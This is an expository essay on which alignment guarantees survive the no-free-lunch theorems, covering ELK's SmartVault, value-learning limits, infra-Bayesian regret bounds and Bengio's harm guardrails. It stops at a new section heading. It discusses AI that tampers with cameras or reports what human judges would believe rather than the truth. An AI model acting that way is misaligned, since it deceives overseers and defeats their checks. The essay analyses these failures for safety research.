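# What Alignment Guarantees Should Assume After the No-Free-Lunch Theorems

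## What the no-free-lunch theorems leave open for alignment guarantees

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of the work is empirical. Developers train a model, test it and try to fix the problems they find. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, so some researchers also look for guarantees. A guarantee is a statement of the form "in every case of kind C, the system has property P", which someone proves or argues for before anyone relies on the system. P might be answering questions honestly. The cases of kind C are the guarantee's range.

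Ideally C would contain every possible case. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, rule this out for systems that learn from data. Roughly, no learning method does well in every possible world, because for each method there are worlds in which its guesses about unseen cases are wrong. So nobody can guarantee that such a system will be aligned whatever the world is like. Researchers disagree about how much more follows from the theorems, and the answer affects what they can still hope to guarantee.

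### The theorem on a three-day example

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version of the theorem small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings. Before each breakfast, she predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results from earlier days. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learning method here is a rule that turns each possible past into a guess. There are seven possible pasts (one before day one, two before day two, four before day three), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

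Here is the number of wrong guesses that three of those rules make in each history. All three start by guessing T.

| History | Always guess T | Repeat yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the same holds for the other 125 rules. This is because, for any rule, exactly one history produces each pattern of hits and misses. Suppose the pattern is hit, miss, hit. The rule's first guess is known, so the hit determines what happened on day one. That determines the second guess, the miss then determines what happened on day two, and so on. The eight histories therefore match the eight patterns one to one. So every rule is perfect in one history, wrong throughout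 in one, and has error 1/3 in three and 2/3 in three. The average error is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

Supervised learning, in which a method learns from labelled examples to label new ones, works the same way. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general statement by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit the data. At any unobserved input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions assign each label, so the data give no reason to prefer one label over another.

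Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, and the learner knows that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would say that 0 goes to 0, because they guess that the function is f(x) = x. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits the three observations equally well and sends 0 to 9. In total, about 288 quintillion functions fit. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. Without one, there is no reason to answer 0 rather than 9.

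Ebtekar and colleagues show that our bias toward simple functions cannot originally come from experience. If we treat each past problem, together with its full solution, as one data point, then guessing the next problem's solution is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature starts with a function drawn at random from all possible functions, and only those that answer correctly survive. The creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the initial population was already biased in the right direction.

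### Equal weights and model classes

From the averages, Wolpert drew the strong conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent. If so, cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, would be no better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this claims too much, and their first correction concerns the averaging. Averaging over the eight histories gives each a weight of 1/8. Under those weights, the three breakfasts are like independent coin tosses, so two bad ones carry no information about the third. Weighting the histories equally therefore assumes that learning is impossible, which is why all methods perform equally well on average. Rao and colleagues made much the same point in 1995.

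Wolpert (2020) defends his use of the uniform distribution by saying that he does not advocate it, but uses it as a tool for proving things about non-uniform ones. In 1996 he had argued that anyone who uses a method must show that the real distribution over problems favours it. He had also averaged over distributions, and found that as many favour method A over method B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions only moves the equal weighting up a level, where it needs justification just as much. They seem right, because if a critic has to justify a non-uniform weighting, Wolpert has to justify his uniform one.

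For guarantees, though, the dispute about averages matters less than it seems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no weights: for any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. A guarantee is a claim about every case in its range, so one bad case in that range makes it false, however improbable the case. The weaker statement is therefore enough to rule out a guarantee that covers every situation.

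The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out much else. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, points out that an AI system has to perform well only in our universe, whose laws supply a great deal of structure. That is a fair answer to people who think the theorems make general intelligence impossible. But "our universe" is less satisfactory as the range of a guarantee, because nobody can derive anything from it until they specify which structure they mean.

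The other correction is that many standard learning algorithms need a model class as well as data, whereas the theorems treat an algorithm as a rule from data to conclusions. A model class is the list of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on the training data. For a finite class F and n training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most √(log|F| / 2n). With a million hypotheses and ten thousand examples, the bound is about 2.6 percentage points. It holds for any distribution of the data, provided the training examples are drawn independently from it and new cases come from it too. PAC-Bayes bounds are similar, but a probability distribution over hypotheses partly replaces the list.

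By the same mathematics, the method that picks the hypothesis with the most training errors ends up close to the worst member of F, so the two methods are not equivalent once the class is specified. This is what Sterkenburg and Grünwald mean by a model-relative justification. It is consistent with the theorems because any choice of class is an inductive bias that will be wrong for some worlds.

The bound doesn't show whether F contains any good hypotheses. If every hypothesis in the class is terrible, the method will reliably find one of the least bad, and the guarantee will still be true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They say the choice of class needs its own justification, and that looking for one eventually leads to Hume's problem of why the past should be a guide to the future at all. Alignment researchers can work without solving Hume's problem, as everyone else does, but they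 can't accept a class whose best member is deceptive.

### SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates an alignment problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The AI system that runs the building includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and selects one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted footage still looks fine.

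The predictor must contain information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera shows afterwards. So the obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions like whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI controls the actuators and the judges can tell exactly what happened.

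Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. In the easy scenarios the person is always right, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss (the error score that training pushes down). Their answers differ only when tampering is clever enough to fool people, which is when people most need the honest answer. If the judges sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

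This is the same kind of choice as the one between f(x) = x and the cubic, but it is worse in one respect. Human judgment produced the training labels, so a human simulator, which models that judgment, has a correct account of where the labels came from. It therefore escapes the usual reassurance about no-free-lunch results, which is that sensible methods fail only in unnatural worlds, full of noise or built to trick them. A general preference for simple or natural hypotheses might or might not favour honesty here. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They also decline to rely on more cameras, partly because extra sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they want training strategies that work even in the worst case.

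*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. The agent may instead learn to simulate the evaluation. The paper models the training set-up with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what influences what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its rewards. In its running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun shone.

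"Certain" and "behaviour alone" are important qualifications. The proof covers strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform equally well, and it gives no probability that training ends with the wrong one. It doesn't cover a strategy that looks at the network's internals, or one whose inductive bias happens to favour translators. But a guarantee that relies on such a bias must include what the bias is and why it should hold.

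### Learning what people value

Learning human values runs into the same difficulty. Without assumptions about the function that describes human values, no algorithm can take some data about what people value and extrapolate correctly in every setting, or even always flag the settings in which it can't. The reason is the same as for the lack of a perfect oatmeal predictor. This result is mild on its own, because the argument applies equally to recognising images, which machines do well. But anyone who argues that a value learner will work has to make assumptions about human values, and ought to say which.

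Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a no-free-lunch result that is harder to dismiss. They assume the learner knows what a person would do in every situation. The learner must then split this behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person, with all their biases, turns wants into actions). Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. An agent that cannot narrow down the reward may incur large regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

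A preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer what people want from how they act. The simplest ways to split behaviour into wants and a way of pursuing them include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and acts anyway, or a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do exactly what they do. And for any reasonable split, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since the complexity of an explanation depends on the language that expresses it. Still, it means that more data can't settle the question as they can for images, because the learner already has all the behavioural data. The learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about how people's actions relate to their wants, and it can't get these from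 observation alone.

### Standards that are too easy to meet

ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, but "worst case" means little until we specify the range of cases a guarantee covers. The worst case is the least favourable case in that range, while average-case performance weights each case by its probability. If the range includes every possible history, every oatmeal rule has the same worst case, three wrong guesses out of three, so no rule can do better in the worst case than any other.

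The alignment researcher David Dalrymple argued in the discussion under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that brute-force search, which tries every option, is already worst-case optimal. No method can beat it in the worst case, because the one good option might be the last one the method checks. Dalrymple therefore considers the worst-case problem trivial and thinks progress requires moving on to the average case, which is harder.

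Another participant objected that people want an acceptable outcome, and that the best achievable worst case will usually be unacceptably bad. That seems the right objection for alignment. A system's chance of deceiving people could be as low as any method can guarantee across all possible worlds and still be too high to reassure anyone. A method that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but there will usually be no such method unless some possible worlds are ruled out.

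The same discussion contains two ways around the theorems. One is to require low regret in the worst case, which compares the learner with a stated set of rivals rather than with perfection. The other is to assume the worst about one facet of the environment and make ordinary statistical assumptions about the rest. ARC does something like the second. Its researchers play a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker tries to describe a plausible case where it fails. Such cases cover a much smaller range than everything logically possible.

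### When a class of rewards is learnable

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows exactly how small the range has to be for one simplified alignment problem. In this problem, an existing model, called the reference policy, produces several candidate responses to a prompt. Each response is either good or bad according to a true reward function that the learner does not know. The learner has a class of reward functions that includes the true one, and a finite set of training prompts with candidate responses and labels for the good ones. Given a new prompt and a new batch of candidates, it has to pick a good response with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

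Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of reward functions is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. To define this dimension, suppose we have a list of d items, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. There are 2ᵈ ways to choose a winner in every pair. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some list has, for each of these ways, a reward function in the class that approves all the winners and rejects all the losers. Knowing the winners in some pairs on such a list doesn't help predict the winners in the others.

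The half of the proof that rules out learning is a no-free-lunch argument. If the training data consist of 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, they include responses from at most 10,000 pairs. If the class leaves 400,000 comparisons open, one can arrange the prompts and responses so that, at least three times in four, a new batch of ten candidates contains nothing from a pair that appeared in training. In those cases the learner can do no better than guess at even odds, so it picks a bad response at least 3/8 of the time overall, on average over the possible reward functions. If the class has infinite dimension, the same argument applies to any finite training set. The class of all reward functions on infinitely many prompts has infinite dimension, so no one can cover "whatever people turn out to want", even in this favorable setting.

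For the positive half, the learner trains a comparator on pairs with one good and one bad response, then runs a tournament among the candidates. If the comparator gets all such pairs right, each good response beats every bad one, so a good response must win the tournament.

Learning to choose well can be much easier than learning the reward function. In one example, each prompt has two possible responses. The first is good under every reward function in the class, but the class includes every possible way of labelling the second responses good or bad. No finite sample would reveal which second responses are good. Yet the alignment dimension is zero, and a learner needs no training data because it can return the first response if that is among the candidates and the second if not. This example is a reason not to conclude from Armstrong and Mindermann that safe behaviour requires a full account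 of human values.

The theorem applies only under narrow conditions. Rewards must be all or nothing, the true reward function must belong to the class, and the reference policy must have at least a fixed chance of giving a good response to practically every prompt. New prompts must come from the same source as the training prompts, and the labels must be correct. SmartVault is designed to break the last two conditions, since its dangerous questions are unlike the training questions and people would label them wrongly. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) uses "no free lunch" for a different limit, the amount of communication needed to reach agreement. He proves that N people and AI systems who must agree on M objectives to within ε may have to exchange on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however rational they are. He concludes that encoding all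 human values is intractable.

### Four candidates for C

An alignment guarantee should take the form "for every case in C, property P holds" and define C explicitly. The theorems exclude only a C that contains everything, and the literature offers four serious candidates for a smaller one. C can be the worlds given weight by a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds fixed before seeing any data. It can be the models that a particular training process actually produces, rather than all the models that would fit the same data. It can be everything that an adversary, human or machine, could do with limited computation, access or permitted moves. Or it can be the cases for which someone can tell a plausible failure story, meaning a concrete account, consistent with everything known about the world, of how the method leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists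 correction.

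## Guarantees relative to a prior over worlds

Nearly all logically possible worlds are noise, but in the actual world a few physical laws hold everywhere anyone has looked, and most things that happen today resemble things that happened yesterday. So it seems reasonable to want a guarantee that is strong in regular worlds like this one, even if it is weak in others. A prior can provide this by giving more regular worlds larger weights and letting the strength of the guarantee in each world depend on its weight. No world needs weight zero, so nobody has to list in advance which worlds to exclude.

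### Evidence that real data are simple

The usual measure of regularity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program (in some fixed programming language) that outputs the data. Most bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Among strings of any given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Data drawn uniformly at random, as in Wolpert's averages, are therefore almost always incompressible.

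In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues checked how far real data are from uniformly random. They compressed large sets of Amazon reviews and speech recordings with the ordinary compression program bzip2, then added the size of the program needed to decompress them. The total was 393 megabytes for the reviews and 8.36 gigabytes for the speech. When they randomly shuffled the same data before compressing them, the totals were 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the saving comes from structure in the data and not just from a wasteful file format. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as well as the reviews did has more than a billion zeros after the decimal point.

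Simple data help only a learner that prefers simple answers, and neural networks seem to. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, such as records of airline delays, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on the pictures. The networks predicted well, although the pictures had no spatial structure to use. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to number sequences fell exponentially as the formulas behind them got longer, and its largest version favoured simple sequences more than its smaller ones did. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

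These models are old now, but the field has kept moving towards a few general architectures that handle almost every kind of data, as one would expect if the argument is right. The argument is less helpful for safety. A world in which one action is fatal can be almost as simple as a world in which the same action is harmless, since the difference may be a single extra line in the program. We also can't infer from compressed reviews whether SmartVault's honest reporter is simpler than the one that simulates a human.

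### What the prior guarantees

The basic guarantee concerns prediction. Suppose a predictor observes a stream of events and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its log loss on each event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 10 bits when p is 1/1024.

Write P(i) for the prior weight of world i, and Pᵢ(x) for the probability of the whole sequence of events x if world i is the true one. A Bayesian predictor gives the sequence the weighted average

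M(x) = Σᵢ P(i) Pᵢ(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true world. If that world has weight w and gives the sequence probability P\*(x), then M(x) ≥ w P\*(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P\*(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the predictor's total loss, because the probabilities of successive events multiply and so their logarithms add. The first term on the right is the total loss of someone who knew the true world from the start. The predictor's excess loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess never exceeds 100 bits, however many predictions there are. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits each.

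The derivation assumes only that w > 0, which means that the true world is among those the learner considers. This assumption is called realizability. The derivation doesn't require events to be independent or the future to resemble the past.

It also partly answers the question of whose prior to use. If one person's prior gives the true world a thousand times less weight than another's, the first person's allowance is about ten bits larger. A simplicity prior gives a world whose shortest program has K bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Changing the programming language then changes the allowance by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. Over a long run of predictions, people with quite different priors will do about equally well, as long as none of them gives the truth negligible weight.

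However, the bound limits only the total loss, which can all come from one prediction. Suppose a plant has a valve that nobody has opened. In one possible world, opening it is harmless. In another, otherwise identical world, opening it destroys the plant. The prior gives the second world weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the first world all the rest, but the second world is the true one. Until someone opens the valve, the two worlds make identical predictions, so no amount of data shifts the weights. The predictor then puts the chance of disaster at about 1 in 10³⁰, someone opens the valve, and the plant is destroyed. The predictor loses 100 bits on that prediction and none on any other, which is exactly the total the bound allows.

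The choice of prior matters a great deal here. The ten bits that hardly affected long-run accuracy change the estimated chance of disaster by a factor of a thousand. People want a low average loss from a weather forecaster, but an alignment guarantee has to cover individual cases like the valve.

### Regret bounds, traps and advisers

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let people design an AI and prove it aligned under reasonable assumptions about the world. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which puts a simplicity prior on all computable worlds and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

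By definition, AIXI does as well as possible on average over its prior, but it may do very badly in a particular world. Kosoy's example is an agent whose prior gives significant probability to the hypothesis that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. She calls this Bayesian paranoia. To rule it out, she wants regret bounds, which guarantee that the agent's total regret grows more slowly than time in every world of a stated class, so that its average regret goes to zero.

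Such bounds are harder to get for agents than for predictors. Suppose a reward lies behind a password of 40 binary digits. A predictor that doesn't know the password loses at most about 40 bits because of it. An agent has to guess the password, which can take up to about a trillion attempts. So a world can be simple to describe and still take an agent far too long to learn.

Traps, which are situations the agent can't leave, such as death, are a worse problem. Kosoy illustrates this with two actions, A and B, and two worlds. In the first world, A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step and B to a reward of +1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that picks A with probability p has an expected regret of 2p per step in the first world and 2(1 − p) in the second. These add up to 2, so in at least one of the worlds the regret is 1 or more per step, forever. The agent learns which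 world it is in only after making a choice it can't undo. No agent can therefore have a regret bound on a class that contains both worlds, and most of learning theory excludes traps.

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate. At any step, it may hand the decision to an adviser, who might be a human. Her 2019 theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least some minimum chance of taking a best action. The agent acts alone when its remaining hypotheses imply that this is safe, and delegates otherwise. It also learns from the adviser's choices. In the example, if the adviser picks B, the agent learns which world it is in. With finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, the agent's average regret then goes to zero even though the world contains traps.

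This is a gain because it replaces an assumption about the world (no traps) with one about a person. But the guarantee assumes that the adviser is safe, which is uncomfortably close to assuming what it was meant to establish. It also covers only traps that the adviser would avoid. A person advising the planner in SmartVault could not understand most of the plans.

When Kosoy set out the agenda in 2018, another researcher questioned whether anyone needs regret bounds to justify a prior. The researcher argued that evolution tries many priors, that there are plenty of simple ones to try, and that the animals that survive are those whose priors suit our world. An AI could likewise have a fixed prior that works here, without a theorem about a broad class of worlds. Kosoy replied that it can't be just a coincidence that an intelligent agent does well in our world, and that a theory on which it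 is a coincidence fails to capture what intelligence is. It is also hard to see why evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment if intelligent agents do well only on average over a huge collection of worlds. The other researcher came to agree that the existence of a simple prior that does well in our universe needs an explanation, and that Bayesian reasoning doesn't provide one, but still did not expect learning theory to yield an algorithm that people would be happy to trust with big decisions.

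Evolution is a poor way to choose a prior for safety. It removed bad priors through the deaths of the animals that had them, and that method is useless for a mistake we can make only once. Selection also needs a suitable bias to start from, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed, so evolution can't be the only source of the prior. Designers therefore have to argue for one. Theory can make their assumptions clear, but it doesn't settle how cautious the prior should be. Kosoy suspects that some optimism is part of being rational. Early experimenters with electricity, for example, did not know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and they had few other ways to make progress.

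### Sets of distributions in place of one prior

Everything so far depends on realizability, which is hard to believe of any real AI. The world is far larger than the learner and contains other agents just as complex, some of which may be trying to predict the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes one form of this difficulty, the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H will often be too complicated to belong to H itself. So if Bob is a good learner, his strategy is probably outside H, and Alice's guarantee doesn't apply to him.

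A standard response is to assume nothing about the world and promise only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some list. This works for simple problems, but for agents that act over time, such guarantees usually need impossibly large amounts of data.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, lets hypotheses be incomplete instead. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every outcome of every action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions and leaves open which of them applies. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects around it fairly well, but not the people in the house, whose behaviour may depend in unpredictable ways on what the robot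 did before. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be exact about the objects while leaving a wide range of possibilities for how the people behave.

Formally, a hypothesis h assigns to each action a a convex set h(a) of distributions over outcomes (convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member). The value of an action is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, and the value of the hypothesis is the value of its best action:

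v(a) = min over P in h(a) of the expected reward, and V = max over a of v(a).

In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution from the set, taking into account everything the learner has done. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is T × V for the true hypothesis, minus its expected total reward. This compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will choose.

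Realizability now requires only that some hypothesis in the class be true, even if it is incomplete. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and a learner with low regret against all of them gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable true one guarantees. A hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so someone still has to supply constraints that are both true and informative.

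Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), a group outside Kosoy's, built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first tested it on two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first machine pays better for a long time, because the mechanism could lower that machine's probability once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine, so this test distinguishes the infra-Bayesian agent only from Bayesian agents with more unusual priors.

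Their second test is more informative. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better machine also sometimes takes 1,000 points from the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which machine is better, but none for whether the world is risky, so it prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in this comparison always take the action that looks best given their current beliefs.

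| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent outperforms a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong and matches one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution makes its regret about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe is, and it probably is for an AI that might deceive its operators. But the agent was cautious about rigged machines because Aryal and colleagues had included them among its hypotheses. It would have had no protection against a danger missing from those hypotheses.

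Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on the unavoidable regret for a given class of hypotheses. The bounds don't quite meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret that grows as a power of T with an exponent below 1. For one standard kind of problem, in which the agent plays many short episodes and an adversary influences what happens in each, they lowered the regret from the order of T^(2/3) to the order of √T. Over a million episodes, leaving other factors aside, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. The result places no limit on their algorithm's computation time.

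Kosoy and Pathak then found a case that a computer can handle. In it, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. A simple version of their learner works like this:

1. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action. At the start this region is very small.
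2. It picks an action for which the region contains no possible outcome, if there is one, and otherwise the action with the best worst case.
3. It repeats that action many times and averages the results.
4. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it, and then goes back to step 2.

Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many. This version has regret of order T^(2/3). A refined version runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than √T here. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which makes an efficient learner for them unlikely. They call the result a small step, which is fair, since linear equations between two balls are much simpler than a household with people in it.

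Another gap matters more for safety, which is that the recent results relax realizability only where mistakes are reversible. The learner makes progress by being too optimistic. Its region starts out too small, so actions look better than they are until it has tried them. This optimism is harmless in these problems because a bad choice only loses the learner some reward and the next round offers the same options as before, but it could be fatal in an environment with a trap.

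### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of the single catastrophic prediction more directly. It proposes a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the risk of each action an AI proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high. But the true probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows which one is.

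They compare the situation to a committee of people with different theories, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it always defers to the member who predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the risk, but any crank can veto everything. They propose deferring to the member who predicts the most harm among those whose theories are still plausible.

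A number α between 0 and 1 determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. With posteriors of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α = 0.05, it keeps the first three and drops the fourth, because 1% is less than 5% of the combined 100%. It then takes the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

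By the theorem, if α < δw, where w is again the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this estimate for any action. The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory can mislead a Bayesian learner for a while, but the chance that they ever push the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δw. Since δw is more than α, the guardrail never drops the true theory, and the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

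The data need not be independent. If they are, a simpler rule also works after enough observations: choose the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. But the theorem for that case doesn't give the number of observations needed.

Unlike the log-loss bound, the guardrail can prevent the valve from being opened. The theory on which the valve is deadly still has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so with a small enough α it stays on the list and the guardrail blocks the action. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³³. With α that small, almost any theory that the data haven't clearly refuted can block an action, and almost any action is a disaster on some theory. Users also have to know roughly how small w is before they can choose α, so they still face the question of whose prior to use when they decide how cautious to be.

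Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation with 1,024 possible theories, in which an agent chooses among ten slot machines and the game ends in an explosion if a payout is too high. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With α near one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories. A limit on the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying.

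They also consider a version of the SmartVault problem. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the data can't separate them. A small enough α keeps both on the list. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at it. This shows an advantage of keeping a set of theories over relying on a single best guess.

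The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. It requires the true theory to have positive prior weight, and it requires exact posteriors, which no realistic system could compute. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems and suggest that theories might need to explain only part of the world, an idea close to Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses.

### Bengio's later proposal

The latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), deals with the second assumption. The paper describes a proposed system, the Scientist AI, whose core is a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the network learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail uses the network's own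 estimates of harm to withhold any answer that would raise the risk too much.

The worry is that training might by bad luck produce a dangerous network, one whose errors hide harm from the guardrail in a coordinated way. To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues group all possible networks into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when the networks have their random starting weights, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training

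probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

If one network in a million is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous networks at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a thousand.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the guarantee's strength depends entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and few of the ways to be wrong are coordinated. The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards the dangerous networks. Both arguments are plausible, but neither C nor R can be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous networks, since finding many could refute these arguments. A search that found none would not prove that R is small.

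The theorem also defines danger differently from the 2024 theorem. A network is dangerous if the expected harm from using it, under the ideal posterior given all the data, is too high. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the ideal posterior may not account for it, and a harmful network then counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. They must separately assume that the guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment if the network matched the posterior exactly.

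The two theorems cover different failures. The 2024 theorem protects against a posterior that favours the wrong theory, but it requires computing that posterior exactly. The 2026 theorem allows for imperfect training and assumes the posterior is good enough to rely on. Nobody has yet proved a bound that covers both failures. Much of the later theorem's strength also comes from a claim about which networks training tends to produce, and a prior over worlds can't supply that claim.

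## Guarantees about the models a training process produces

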